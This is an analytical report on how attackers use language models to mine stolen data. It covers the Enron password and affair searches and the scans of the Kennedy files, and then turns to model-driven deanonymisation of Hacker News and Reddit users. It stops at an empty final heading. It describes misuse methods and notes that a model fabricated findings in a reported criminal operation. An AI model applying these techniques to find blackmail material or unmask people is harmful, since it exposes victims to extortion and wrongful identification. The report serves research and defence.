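# How attackers use language models to search stolen data and trace people online

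## How stolen data was used before language models

Breached data means files or records taken from an organisation or a person without permission, whether or not they have been published. Criminals run a large trade in stolen passwords, personal details and company secrets, and they have long held more material than they could read. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise, write and answer questions, might do that reading for them. How much this would change depends on what criminals already managed without the models.

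### Where the data comes from

Much stolen data comes from intrusions into the networks of companies and public bodies. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) lists 4,080 separate breaches from a year of US notification filings, affecting at least 375 million people. Of those people, 192.7 million were affected by a single ransomware attack on the health-payments company Change Healthcare in February 2024.

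The 2026 edition of an annual study by Verizon, the US telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 such breaches. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases. That put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time, though stolen passwords were still involved at some stage in 39%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted hunting for flaws, so slow patching is a likelier cause of the rise than AI. The organisations surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier.

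Other data comes from individual computers infected with an infostealer, malicious software that copies passwords, browsing records and other details. The data taken from a machine is packaged as an infostealer log. *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), an assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, reports that infostealers also take session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief who has one can often enter an account without a password. Microsoft found one infostealer, Lumma, on more than 394,000 Windows computers.

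In *Inside the Synthient Threat Data*, Troy Hunt examined a collection of such logs containing 183 million email addresses. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked. Most rows held just a website, an email address and a password, but even these revealed a lot about people. One subscriber's list included online casinos, cryptocurrency sites and VPN services, while another's was full of Greek websites. Criminals also repost the same logs repeatedly, and Hunt already had 91% of the addresses on file.

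Passwords from older company breaches end up in merged collections. Hunt describes one with 1.96 billion email addresses and 1.3 billion passwords in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*. When Hunt asked a handful of subscribers to check their own entries, several recognised passwords they had last used about ten years before, and two found passwords they were still using. Others, including Hunt, did not recognise some of the passwords listed with their address, so a buyer of such a collection gets a fair amount of useless data along with working passwords.

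Specialist data brokers advertise stolen data on forums such as BreachForums and increasingly close their deals in encrypted messaging apps, where a subscription to a channel of infostealer logs costs tens to hundreds of dollars. Europol lists "unanalysed" logs and data dumps among the goods for sale, and thinks it likely that some criminals specialise in extracting and analysing the contents for others.

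### How criminals make money from it

The simplest method is to try a stolen password on other sites. People reuse passwords, so an email address and password taken from a hobby forum may also open a shopping or email account. Criminals call the automated version credential stuffing. Software tries each pair on many websites, so nobody has to read the stolen data. Hunt attributes the 2023 breach of the genetic-testing company 23andMe to credential stuffing.

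Fraud requires somewhat more knowledge of the victim. A date of birth and an identity number may be enough to apply for a loan in someone else's name. A fraudster who also knows the victim's age, interests and location can tell a more believable story. One who knows how a company's executives deal with its finance staff can pose as an executive and ask for a transfer. Criminals sell card details through automated shops, where buyers search the listings and pay without dealing with a seller.

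Some thieves, known as initial access brokers, offer working logins to company networks for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, according to SpyCloud's summary of Verizon's figures. Ransomware attackers regularly buy these logins. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered an infostealer infection or a password leak in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days of it. SpyCloud, which sells protection against such leaks, treats them as an early warning. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven such leaks a year and large ones twenty, so many would fall shortly before an attack by chance.

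Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. A core group writes the software and runs the negotiation and leak sites, while affiliates carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with the group. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes Qilin as a dominant ransomware family in 2025. Its affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom. Access to the newest version of LockBit, a rival, costs about $500. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, and almost anyone can join the affiliate programmes that are open to the public.

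Most of these groups also copy the victim's files so they can demand money in return for not publishing or selling them. This is called data extortion, and some groups now do only this, without encrypting anything. The group CL0P has run the same scheme five times since 2021. It buys a flaw that the maker of some widely used business software does not yet know about, copies data from as many of that product's users as it can, and demands money from each. Coveware, a company that handles ransom cases for victims, has estimated how many paid (*Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, 2026).

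| Software exploited | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | no figure | among the lowest of the five |

The falling share of victims who paid is a little misleading up to MOVEit. If the figures are accurate, 2.5% of MOVEit's 2,000 to 3,000 victim organisations paid, which is 50 to 75 payers and more than in either earlier campaign. The number of payers collapsed only after MOVEit.

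Europol and Coveware disagree about whether victims are now more likely to pay to stop publication than to recover their files. Europol reports that many are, because companies have become better at restoring lost data. Coveware holds that encryption still puts more pressure on victims and that theft alone rarely brings a large settlement. Europol gives no figures. Coveware does, but they come only from its own cases, and not all of them support its argument. In the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of its theft-only victims paid, compared with about 20% across all cases.

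Coveware gives three reasons for refusing to pay. A company that pays still has to notify regulators, may still face lawsuits, and cannot check that the thieves have deleted anything. Very few victims paid in the Oracle campaign, even though the data was often sensitive and victims generally could not work out what had been taken, which should have helped the extortionists. A thief who has read the files can make a more frightening threat, but the same reasons for refusing still apply.

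### Why reading was the bottleneck

Some valuable data in a stolen archive has a fixed format. A US Social Security number has nine digits in a set layout, and a payment card number includes a check digit that lets a program rule out most random strings of digits. A simple program can find these numbers in a million files by matching the pattern. Emails about a planned merger, contracts and scanned letters from doctors have no such format, so before language models somebody had to read them and see why they mattered.

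Leaks contain plenty of both kinds. Lab 1's *Monumental fraud and attack risks exposed as study of 141 million leaked* (2025) analyzes 141,168,340 files from 1,297 ransomware and data breach incidents, an average of about 109,000 files per incident. Social Security numbers appeared in 51% of the incidents, international bank account numbers in 36% and cryptographic keys, which can open protected systems, in 18%. Pattern matching works well on these, but human resources data also appeared in 82% of incidents, customer-service records in 67% and bank statements in 49%. Financial documents of all types appeared in 93% of incidents and made up 41% of all files.

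Lab 1 sells this kind of analysis to companies worried about their exposure, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its percentages also count every incident in which an item appears, so a leak with one Social Security number counts as much as a leak with a million. All the files came from data already in the public domain, which probably leaves out many victims who paid to keep theirs private. These limits don't undermine the basic finding that leaks contain large, mixed collections of office documents. Lab 1's chief executive also says that criminals now behave "like data scientists" when working through these documents, but the announcement gives no example. Lab 1 (2025) itself announced a product the same month that uses a language model to summarise leaked documents for its customers.

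The best evidence of how long it took to read stolen data comes from Synnovis, which runs blood and tissue testing for hospitals in south-east London. Criminals attacked the company in June 2024 and published the files they had stolen 17 days later. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), working out whose data was in the files took more than a year because they were "unstructured, incomplete and fragmented". Synnovis (2025) says a large team of forensic experts and data specialists needed custom processes to piece the material together. Many of the test results would have meant little to a reader without medical training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Synnovis Finally Issues Breach Notification After 2024 Ransomware Attack* quotes the company as saying that the thieves took the data "in haste and in a random manner".

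Thieves would have needed less than a year, though, because they didn't have to identify every organisation and patient affected, as Synnovis did. An extortionist could stop at the first dozen damaging documents, but still needed some way to find them.

In July 2022 the ransomware group ALPHV announced a searchable database of more than 100,000 of its victims' documents. Visitors could search by file name or content, and the tool also recognised text inside images and PDFs, according to SecurityWeek's *ALPHV Ransomware Gang Creates Searchable Database With Victim Data*. TechRepublic's *ALPHV's ransomware makes it easy to search data from targets* quotes ALPHV telling its affiliates that this would make the data "more usable for the cybercriminal community". Thieves therefore had full-text search, even of scanned documents, before the current generation of language models. But a keyword search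 only matches words, so a search for "bribe" misses an email in which two managers arrange one without using the word.

In August 2025 DragonForce, another ransomware group with affiliates, began to offer them a paid "data analysis service". It examines the stolen files and the victim company, then produces call scripts, draft letters to management and something resembling legal advice. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* (2025) puts the fee at up to 23% of the ransom and says that DragonForce markets the service to affiliates whose victims have revenue of at least $15 million a year. On a ransom of $325,000, Coveware's median for the last quarter of 2025, 23% is about $75,000. The report does not say whether people or software read the files. The revenue threshold suggests that DragonForce did not think the service worth selling for small victims. If a model makes reading cheap enough,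 that threshold should fall. An experiment on half a million Enron emails has since quantified this idea.

### Uplift, and three questions for every case

Criminals already had pattern matching, keyword search and paid analysts before language models, so an attacker's use of a model is weak evidence that the model made a difference. The useful measure is uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and what the same attacker could achieve with other available tools. If a thief's model finds a file called "passwords", the uplift is close to zero, because a search by file name would have found it.

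Three questions apply to every reported case. What did the model do? What would the attacker have managed without it? And who says so?

News reports are often unclear about what the model did. "AI-powered" may mean that a model read the stolen files and picked out the damaging ones, or that it corrected the spelling in a ransom note. Ransomware groups now use models for several tasks, some of which matter much more than others.

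It is usually hardest to establish what an attacker would have managed without a language model, because nobody can watch the same attack twice. In one attempt, Verizon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examined 793 users Anthropic had acted against for breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. SpyCloud reports that the median technique these users sought help with already had 55 known malicious tools that could perform it, and that fewer than 2.5% of the techniques counted as rare. This suggests that the models add little to what a skilled attacker can already do. However, a beginner may be unable to use any of the 55 tools, and SpyCloud adds that less sophisticated attackers now run campaigns that once took real expertise. The count also concerns techniques for attacking computer systems, so it does not measure how well a thief could have read 100,000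 office documents unaided.

Almost everyone who describes these attacks has an interest in how they are described. Security companies sell defenses against them. Model developers can see what users did with their own systems but much less of what happened elsewhere, and victims often prefer to say nothing. Criminals are even less reliable sources. Europol notes that data brokers overstate the value of what they hold and pass off old leaks as new, and analysts at Google Cloud have seen extortionists, including people associated with the group BABUK 2.0, invent and exaggerate attacks. A gang's claims about its use of AI deserve no more trust than its claims about its victims, at least until there is confirmation from a victim's own investigators or a model provider's logs.

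## The Enron experiment: searching half a million emails for secrets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model with an older search tool on the emails of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The collection holds half a million emails that 150 employees sent or received, and it has been public for more than twenty years. Because the archive is public, researchers can run both tools over the same files, which no real theft allows.

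Half of the study's eight authors worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the tests used both companies' models. Their employers benefit when models look capable but not when they look dangerous, so it is hard to say in which direction that interest might have biased the study. The study also includes demonstrations in which models found flaws in little-used browser extensions and carried out steps of an attack on test accounts and servers. Its data searches are more relevant to what criminals can do with files they already have.

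### Many victims or close attention to each

The study starts from a simple formula for what an attack is worth to someone who wants money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of the attack

The last term is the upfront cost of getting in, such as finding a software flaw or buying stolen passwords, which an attacker pays once. The cost of reading a victim's files and deciding what to threaten comes out of the profit per victim, so the attacker pays it again for each new victim.

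Criminals have therefore had to choose between reaching many victims and studying each one closely. They could send the same fraudulent message to a million people or spend weeks researching one bank. Ransomware is well suited to the first approach because almost everyone wants their files back, so criminals can use the same software and the same demand on every victim without reading the files.

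Attackers who make the same demand of every victim also collect less than they could. Some victims have backups and lose little when an attacker encrypts their computer. They might pay a great deal to keep a particular email private, but until recently a person had to find it. Carlini and colleagues argue that models let attackers tailor demands to each victim, because reading the victim's files now costs only as much as running the model. If they are right, more people will need the precautions that have mainly concerned senior officials, dissidents and the very rich.

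The study's argument is about capable criminal groups that already run ransomware or large phishing campaigns and are short of money and staff time. It doesn't cover governments, because they can already pay analysts to read stolen data. It also doesn't cover beginners, since the study assumes that the attacker has broken in and knows how to run a model. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people without expertise gain most.

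The experiments also could not measure one part of the formula, the profit per victim. Researchers can test how well a model finds secrets and how much the search costs, but they cannot ethically send threats to see who pays. The profit therefore remains a guess, and CL0P's Oracle campaign showed that even sensitive data may earn little.

### Passwords, card numbers and old scans

For short secrets such as passwords and card numbers, Carlini and colleagues compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a service companies use to find personal data in their own files. Two measures of such a search are precision, the share of flagged items that are real secrets, and recall, the share of all the real secrets that it finds.

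The standard tool found slightly more than 300 passwords in the Enron emails, with a precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. A password can be almost any string of characters, and often only the surrounding sentence shows that it is a password, which favours a system that can use that context.

Searching with a language model cost much more than using the standard tool, which processed the whole collection for $1.50. The cheapest models at the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost roughly $60 to $100. In the paper's calculation, the model became the better buy once each find was worth $0.40 for a password or $4.48 for a credit card number.

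If the model cost $58 to $98 more than the tool, and each card had to be worth $4.48 to justify the extra cost, the model probably found only one or two dozen additional cards. Pattern matching already works well on card numbers.

Both break-even values assume a person can remove the wrong answers for free. This leaves out one of the model's advantages, which is that fewer than one in twenty of its password flags were wrong, compared with about three in ten of the tool's. The values also depend heavily on whose passwords are found. A single working login to a company network, worth about $700, could pay for the search several times over, but many passwords in a twenty-year-old archive no longer work.

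The authors warn against taking the counts too seriously, because office workers emailed passwords much more often around 2001 than they do now. The comparison between the two methods should be more reliable than the counts, though a modern mailbox might give the model fewer chances to outperform the other method.

The model's advantage over the standard tool was larger in some other languages than in English. The researchers translated 1,000 of the emails, half of them containing passwords, into what they count as ten languages, though they name only nine. The standard tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found just 21. The number of passwords the model found varied by no more than 6% between languages.

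The test used translations of American office emails, so it may have missed ways that people writing in Arabic or Bengali mention passwords. Still, the result suggests that the limits of the tools have given victims some accidental protection. Criminals who steal files in a language none of them reads no longer need a translator or a tool built for that language. Similarly, a programmer has to write a separate rule for each country's identity number format, but a model may recognise an unfamiliar format from the words around it.

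The hardest documents were the files on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy that the US government released on 18 March 2025. They consist of 2,343 PDFs with 83,741 scanned pages, including handwritten notes and poor copies. A model flagged 767 different numbers as possible Social Security numbers, and a manual review confirmed 708 of them, a precision of 92.3%. The model refused to transcribe 1,067 pages, a little over 1% of the total.

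For comparison, the researchers tried an older method. They converted the images to text with Tesseract, a widely used program, and then searched the text with a standard tool. Tesseract transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, about half of the total. The search tool found only 142 of these, because it relies on nearby words such as "social security number", and the conversion had often garbled those words or moved them away from the number.

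The model found about five times as many real numbers as the older method. Some of this margin comes from the older method's transcription program, since a better one might have narrowed it. Several pages also contained hundreds of numbers, so the 708 finds were not all separate successes. The test does avoid one weakness of the Enron work. Enron's emails have been public for so long that the models' training data may well include them, but the government released these scans too recently for that to be likely.

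### Secrets that no keyword finds

Criminals could already search stolen data for passwords, though less effectively than with a language model. The study's more novel claim is about secrets that don't appear in any single message. To test it, the researchers sorted the Enron emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise each employee's relationships.

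The model correctly concluded that one man was having an affair with a coworker. It identified one correspondent as his wife, partly because the two of them discussed groceries and errands. He exchanged flirtatious emails with another woman and arranged to meet her for breakfast and share rides to work. A keyword search would have struggled to find the affair because none of these details is damaging alone. An email about breakfast, for example, looks innocent to a reader who doesn't know the man is married.

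This is the study's most striking result, but also one of its least tested. It is a single case, and the study doesn't report how many secrets the model missed. The study also didn't compare the model with a person using a good search engine, so how much the model adds is unknown. The people involved worked at Enron, one of the most closely studied companies in the world, so possible overlap with the training data is a bigger concern here than it was for passwords.

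Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably make the connection, and processing the whole collection with it would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. At that rate, searching a million infected home computers would cost an attacker tens of millions of dollars. The researchers judge that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable.

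The judgement seems weaker for an attacker holding one company's files. DragonForce's analysis service can cost an affiliate about $75,000 on a typical ransom, though that fee covers more than the search. Even so, several thousand dollars to read every employee's mail was already a small expense for corporate extortion in 2025. The price was mainly an obstacle to doing the same to ordinary people.

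The researchers also ran a model over 680 recordings of Enron business calls, about 23 hours of audio, for no more than $15. It identified three discussions that clearly incriminated the company. In one, a caller asked staff to "get a little creative" about a reason for an unscheduled shutdown, apparently as part of a scheme to manipulate the energy supply. A person could have listened to all the calls in a working week, so using the model here only saved some wages.

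One author also supplied 540 photos taken on a phone during 2024. Models used them to work out family members' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions, and found medical information on a scanned invoice. They also reconstructed several trips, though the location data that phones attach to photos would sometimes have revealed these anyway. The authors acknowledge that one researcher's phone is a poor basis for generalising. But the model that examined the photos was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where its maker cannot monitor how they use it.

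### Paying for a million images

A larger image search went much worse. The researchers randomly sampled a million images from LAION, a public collection of 5 billion images from the web, and had a model look for sensitive material. It flagged 210 images in the financial category. Most were harmless, such as stock photos and pictures of mock credit cards. Manual review found 12 with real sensitive financial information.

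At the study's estimate of about $0.01 per image, searching a million images costs about $10,000. To recover that, an attacker would have to make more than $833 from each of the 12 real documents, before paying anyone to look through the 210 flagged images or commit the fraud. Many financial documents are worth far less than that to a criminal.

This calculation slightly understates the model's value, because it assigns the whole cost to the 12 financial documents even though the same search also found personal and sexual images. The main problem was that people rarely post their bank statements on public websites, so even a perfect search would have found few. The author's phone, by contrast, contained scanned personal documents among only 540 photos. An attacker gains more from a model where valuable items are common, and a stolen company archive, with its contracts and personnel files,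 is more like the phone than the web.

### How much errors cost the attacker

Language models sometimes produce false information, which limits their use in hospitals and other places where a mistake can be fatal. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can tolerate these errors much more easily. If 1% or 10% of attempted attacks fail because a model hallucinated, they write, the attacker loses only 1% or 10% of the potential value.

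By their own formula, this is true only when the attack costs almost nothing. Failed attempts reduce revenue but leave the costs unchanged. Let *R* be the revenue without errors, *C* the total cost and *e* the share of attempts that fail. The value of the attack falls from *R* − *C* to (1 − *e*)*R* − *C*, and the proportion of the value lost is

*eR* / (*R* − *C*)

If costs take half of the revenue, a 10% failure rate removes 20% of the profit. An attacker who would just break even without errors loses money at any failure rate above zero. The paper judges that its attacks were not yet profitable in 2025, and errors hurt most under those conditions. Its argument gets stronger as models get cheaper, because *C* shrinks.

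The measured error rates also varied far more than the examples of 1% and 10%. Fewer than 5% of the flagged passwords and about 8% of the numbers from the Kennedy files were wrong, but 94% of the flagged financial images were not what the search was meant to find.

Whether such errors matter depends on how easily the attacker can detect them. A wrong password fails, and software can try the next one. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, similarly argues that attackers exploiting software flaws can easily tell whether an attack has worked, so they can keep trying until one does. An extortionist has no comparable test for an affair. Accusing a faithful husband earns nothing, reveals the theft and makes the next threat less believable. Such errors also occur outside the laboratory. In an operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, the model fabricated findings.

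A person can often catch these mistakes by reading the emails that led to the accusation. For one company's files this is a small job, and the model still saves most of the reading. But at the rate seen in the LAION sample, a search of all 5 billion images would flag about a million, nearly all of them wrongly, and a person would have to check them. The argument that attackers can give close attention to many victims assumes that nobody has to do this checking. The study has not shown that this is true for the subtler secrets.

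### What has changed since May 2025

The paper predicted that price would stop being an obstacle. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and token prices had been falling quickly. By early 2025, GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 was at its launch in 2023, and better at finding passwords in the Enron emails.

The study's broader forecast says the price of a given level of performance fell by between 9 and 900 times over three years. This understates the figure from its source, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI gives that range as the fall per year, with the rate depending on the task and the level of performance. It adds that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

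Epoch AI's data includes the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that detected the affair, on a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Model at or above that level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | $0.48 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 3% of the price, had caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this test three months before the study appeared. Yet Carlini and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for passwords, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably detected the affair. Two models can answer science questions equally well and still differ at piecing together a relationship from hundreds of emails, so applying a general price trend to the 2025 figure cannot give the present cost of the Enron search.

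Later research found that costs fell more slowly than the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of completing a whole test instead of the price per token, because newer models often generate long chains of reasoning, which use more tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

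Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Falling prices therefore help attackers whose tasks need only what the best models could do a year or two ago, and reading office emails may well be such a task. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price tier and reports a slower decline, with prices halving about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and about every 1.55 years in the middle tier.

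Competition pushed language model prices down sharply in 2026. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI introduced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million input tokens, cut the price to $0.20 in July, and released the model's successor at $0.10 in September. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that one index of token prices had fallen 54% since late May and another 48% since late February. Part of the fall came from businesses switching to cheaper open-weight models.

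OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier for roughly 6% of the cost per task. It also lists large-scale document analysis among the uses that can now become economical to run broadly. This is marketing, but the price cuts are real, and an extortionist's search is a form of large-scale document analysis. The 2025 judgement that such searches cost too much therefore needs to be tested again.

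Attackers also have less need for closed models now. Carlini and colleagues used closed models for most of their experiments because these performed best. They noted that providers can watch for misuse only while criminals use such models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. According to Gundlach and colleagues, by November 2025 most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight, although closed models still made the fewest errors.

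The study's assumption that models were still worse than expert humans at finding and exploiting software flaws is also out of date. By November 2025, Carlini described them as "quite good" at exploitation. On a test of about a thousand programs with known flaws, the best result had risen within the year from about 13% to 66%, though the later figure allowed thirty attempts. Carlini also said that tailored blackmail was no longer a "speculative" risk, because recent malware had begun to search victims' files for blackmail material.

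## Identifying pseudonymous people from what they post

In the Enron experiment, the researchers knew whose mail they were searching. But much of what people write online appears under a made-up name, so an attacker who wants to blackmail or harass the writer first has to find out who they are. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this cheaply. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this study and the Enron study.

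### How harmless details single someone out

Suppose a forum user reveals five details, each true of one person in fifty. In a country of 340 million people, 6.8 million share the first. If the details are unrelated, 136,000 people share the first two, 2,720 the first three and 54 the first four, and probably only one person fits all five. An investigator usually needs more than five because real details overlap. A software engineer, for example, is more likely than most people to live near San Francisco. But one rare detail, such as the subject of a thesis, can narrow the search as much as several common ones. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a postcode, a date of birth and a gender single out 87% of Americans.

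Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that film ratings can identify people. Netflix had published customers' ratings without their names for a competition, and they matched some of these to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared films, ratings and dates, gave more weight to obscure films, and named someone only when the best candidate matched clearly better than the second best. It needed data in a fixed format, and someone had to design it for that format.

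In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Each agent had to find one customer among 1,000 from a few of that customer's ratings, slightly altered. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53%. The paper compares the 79% with 56% for the 2008 method, but a version of that method that allowed for the full error in the dates reached 60%. The agents saved a lot of work because they needed only general instructions in ordinary language.

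Older programs could do little with forum posts or stolen office documents because both are prose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. The models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income, and removing obvious identifiers from the text did not reliably prevent this. An attacker who builds a profile from these attributes still has to find the one person who fits it.

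Ko and colleagues tried that second step on search histories that AOL, a US internet company, released in 2006. Given 40 histories, an agent with web access named the searcher in 10 cases that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. They had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not a typical success rate.

### An agent with web access

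Lermen and colleagues first tested whether an agent could identify pseudonymous people entirely on its own. To check its answers, they needed people whose identities they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model gathered information about each user and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The agent then tried to identify each user by searching the web.

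The researchers did the same with two small groups of Reddit users: academics whose usernames gave away their names, and people who had posted their LinkedIn address while asking for career advice. The fourth group was scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025, partly redacted and without names, so the researchers had to check the agent's answers by hand.

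| Group | People | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Reddit, academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit, career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

For Hacker News, recall was 67% and precision 90%, though the published counts leave out one user. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Many of the career-advice users had discussed software jobs only in general terms. The agent found a quarter of them, so each correct name cost $4 to $16 if attempts cost the same as for Hacker News.

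The authors argue that models reduce the effort of deanonymisation more than they expand what is possible, because the agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. They estimate that a person might need hours for each target, but the study did not measure the time saved because no human investigator took part.

The researchers never ran the agent on a truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account. In the interviews, however, the agent probably did identify real people who had not chosen to be named. The researchers defend this by noting that an earlier paper had already reported a similar attack on the same interviews. They had approval from ETH Zurich's ethics board, named nobody, and withheld the agent, their code and the processed data. Withholding the code makes misuse harder, but it also prevents other teams from repeating the experiments exactly.

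### Matching accounts in bulk

The study also tested a method for thousands of targets at once. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, software shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a model compares the shortlist with the target and picks one match or none. The attacker keeps only matches above a chosen level of confidence. Raising that level improves precision but lowers recall. The researchers doubt that model providers can block this use.

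In the first test, the researchers used the method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 people, starting from their LinkedIn profiles. A stalker who knows a victim's name and wants to find their pseudonymous posts faces the same task. Again, the researchers knew the right answers because the users had publicly linked their own accounts, and the researchers removed those links before the test.

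Few people publish such links, so for the other two tests the researchers split Reddit accounts in two and tried to rejoin the halves. In one test, they compared 9,781 users' opinions in Reddit's largest film forum with their opinions in five smaller ones. In the other, they tried to match 5,000 users' older comments to the right set among 10,000 sets of newer ones, after deleting everything from the year in between. The table gives the share of people the method found at 99% precision.

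| Test | Candidates | Older method | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, film opinions | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, before and after a gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The researchers adapted the older method, Narayanan and Shmatikov's, to each test. For LinkedIn, it compared 332 attributes, such as employers, schools and programming languages. Its failure probably makes the language models' advantage look larger than it is, because the method was never meant for this kind of material and the study didn't also compare the models with a human investigator or writing-style analysis. The film test is the closest to the task the method was made for, and both methods started from the same titles, estimated ratings and dates. In that test, the models identified 2.8% of people and the older method identified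 none.

Someone who posts often is much easier to trace, even if each post reveals as little as an opinion about a film. At 90% precision, the models found 48% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places, but only 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both. Almost half of the users were in the one-film group.

### Why false matches multiply

Suppose a tool always flags the right account but also flags a stranger's account once in every 10,000 comparisons. Among 1,000 candidates, it flags the right account and an average of 0.1 wrong ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. Among 100,000 candidates, it flags the right account and an average of ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct, even though its error rate per comparison is the same.

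An attacker with a bigger pool must therefore demand stronger evidence before accepting a match, and will miss more people as a result. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 90% with 10 candidates, 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results, where *N* is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the candidate pool grows tenfold. If that trend continues, recall would be 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. A similar projection for the Reddit accounts with a gap gives about 35% at a million, but it is based on only three pool sizes, and the authors call it coarse.

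These figures all assume that every target has an account somewhere in the pool. A real attacker cannot count on that, and any match for a person without an account is a false one. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of targets who have an account in the pool. Of those targets, the tool matches a share *T* to the right account and a share *M* to the wrong one. Of the targets without an account in the pool, it matches a share *F* to someone else's account.

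The tool's precision, the share of its matches that are correct, depends on how many targets have accounts. Suppose there are 10,000 targets, and the tool correctly matches 50% of those with accounts (*T*), wrongly matches 1% of them (*M*), and wrongly matches 1% of those without accounts (*F*). If all 10,000 have accounts, it makes 5,000 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, so precision is 98%. If only 100 have accounts, it makes 50 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, 99 of them for people without accounts, so precision is 33%.

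The study reports that even when only one target in 10,000 has an account, a version of the method finds at least 9% of the people who do, at 90% precision. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers tested only 5,000 targets who had no account in the pool. In this case, the formula can give 90% precision only if the tool made no false matches among them. A tool that makes one false match per 5,000 such targets on average would have a 37% chance of making none in the test, but its precision would be about 4%.

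Wrong matches matter less to some attackers than to the people wrongly identified. The LinkedIn test yields about 535 correct matches and 59 wrong ones at 90% precision, and about 445 correct and four or five wrong at 99%. A criminal who plans to send scam messages might well choose the lower precision, because it adds about 90 correctly identified targets and wastes only about 55 more messages.

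But each of those 55 people would have a stranger's posts attached to their name. Blackmailers may target them over posts about drug use or an affair, or police may visit them over posts that criticise a government. They would have no easy way to prove that the account isn't theirs.

### How well it works on real targets

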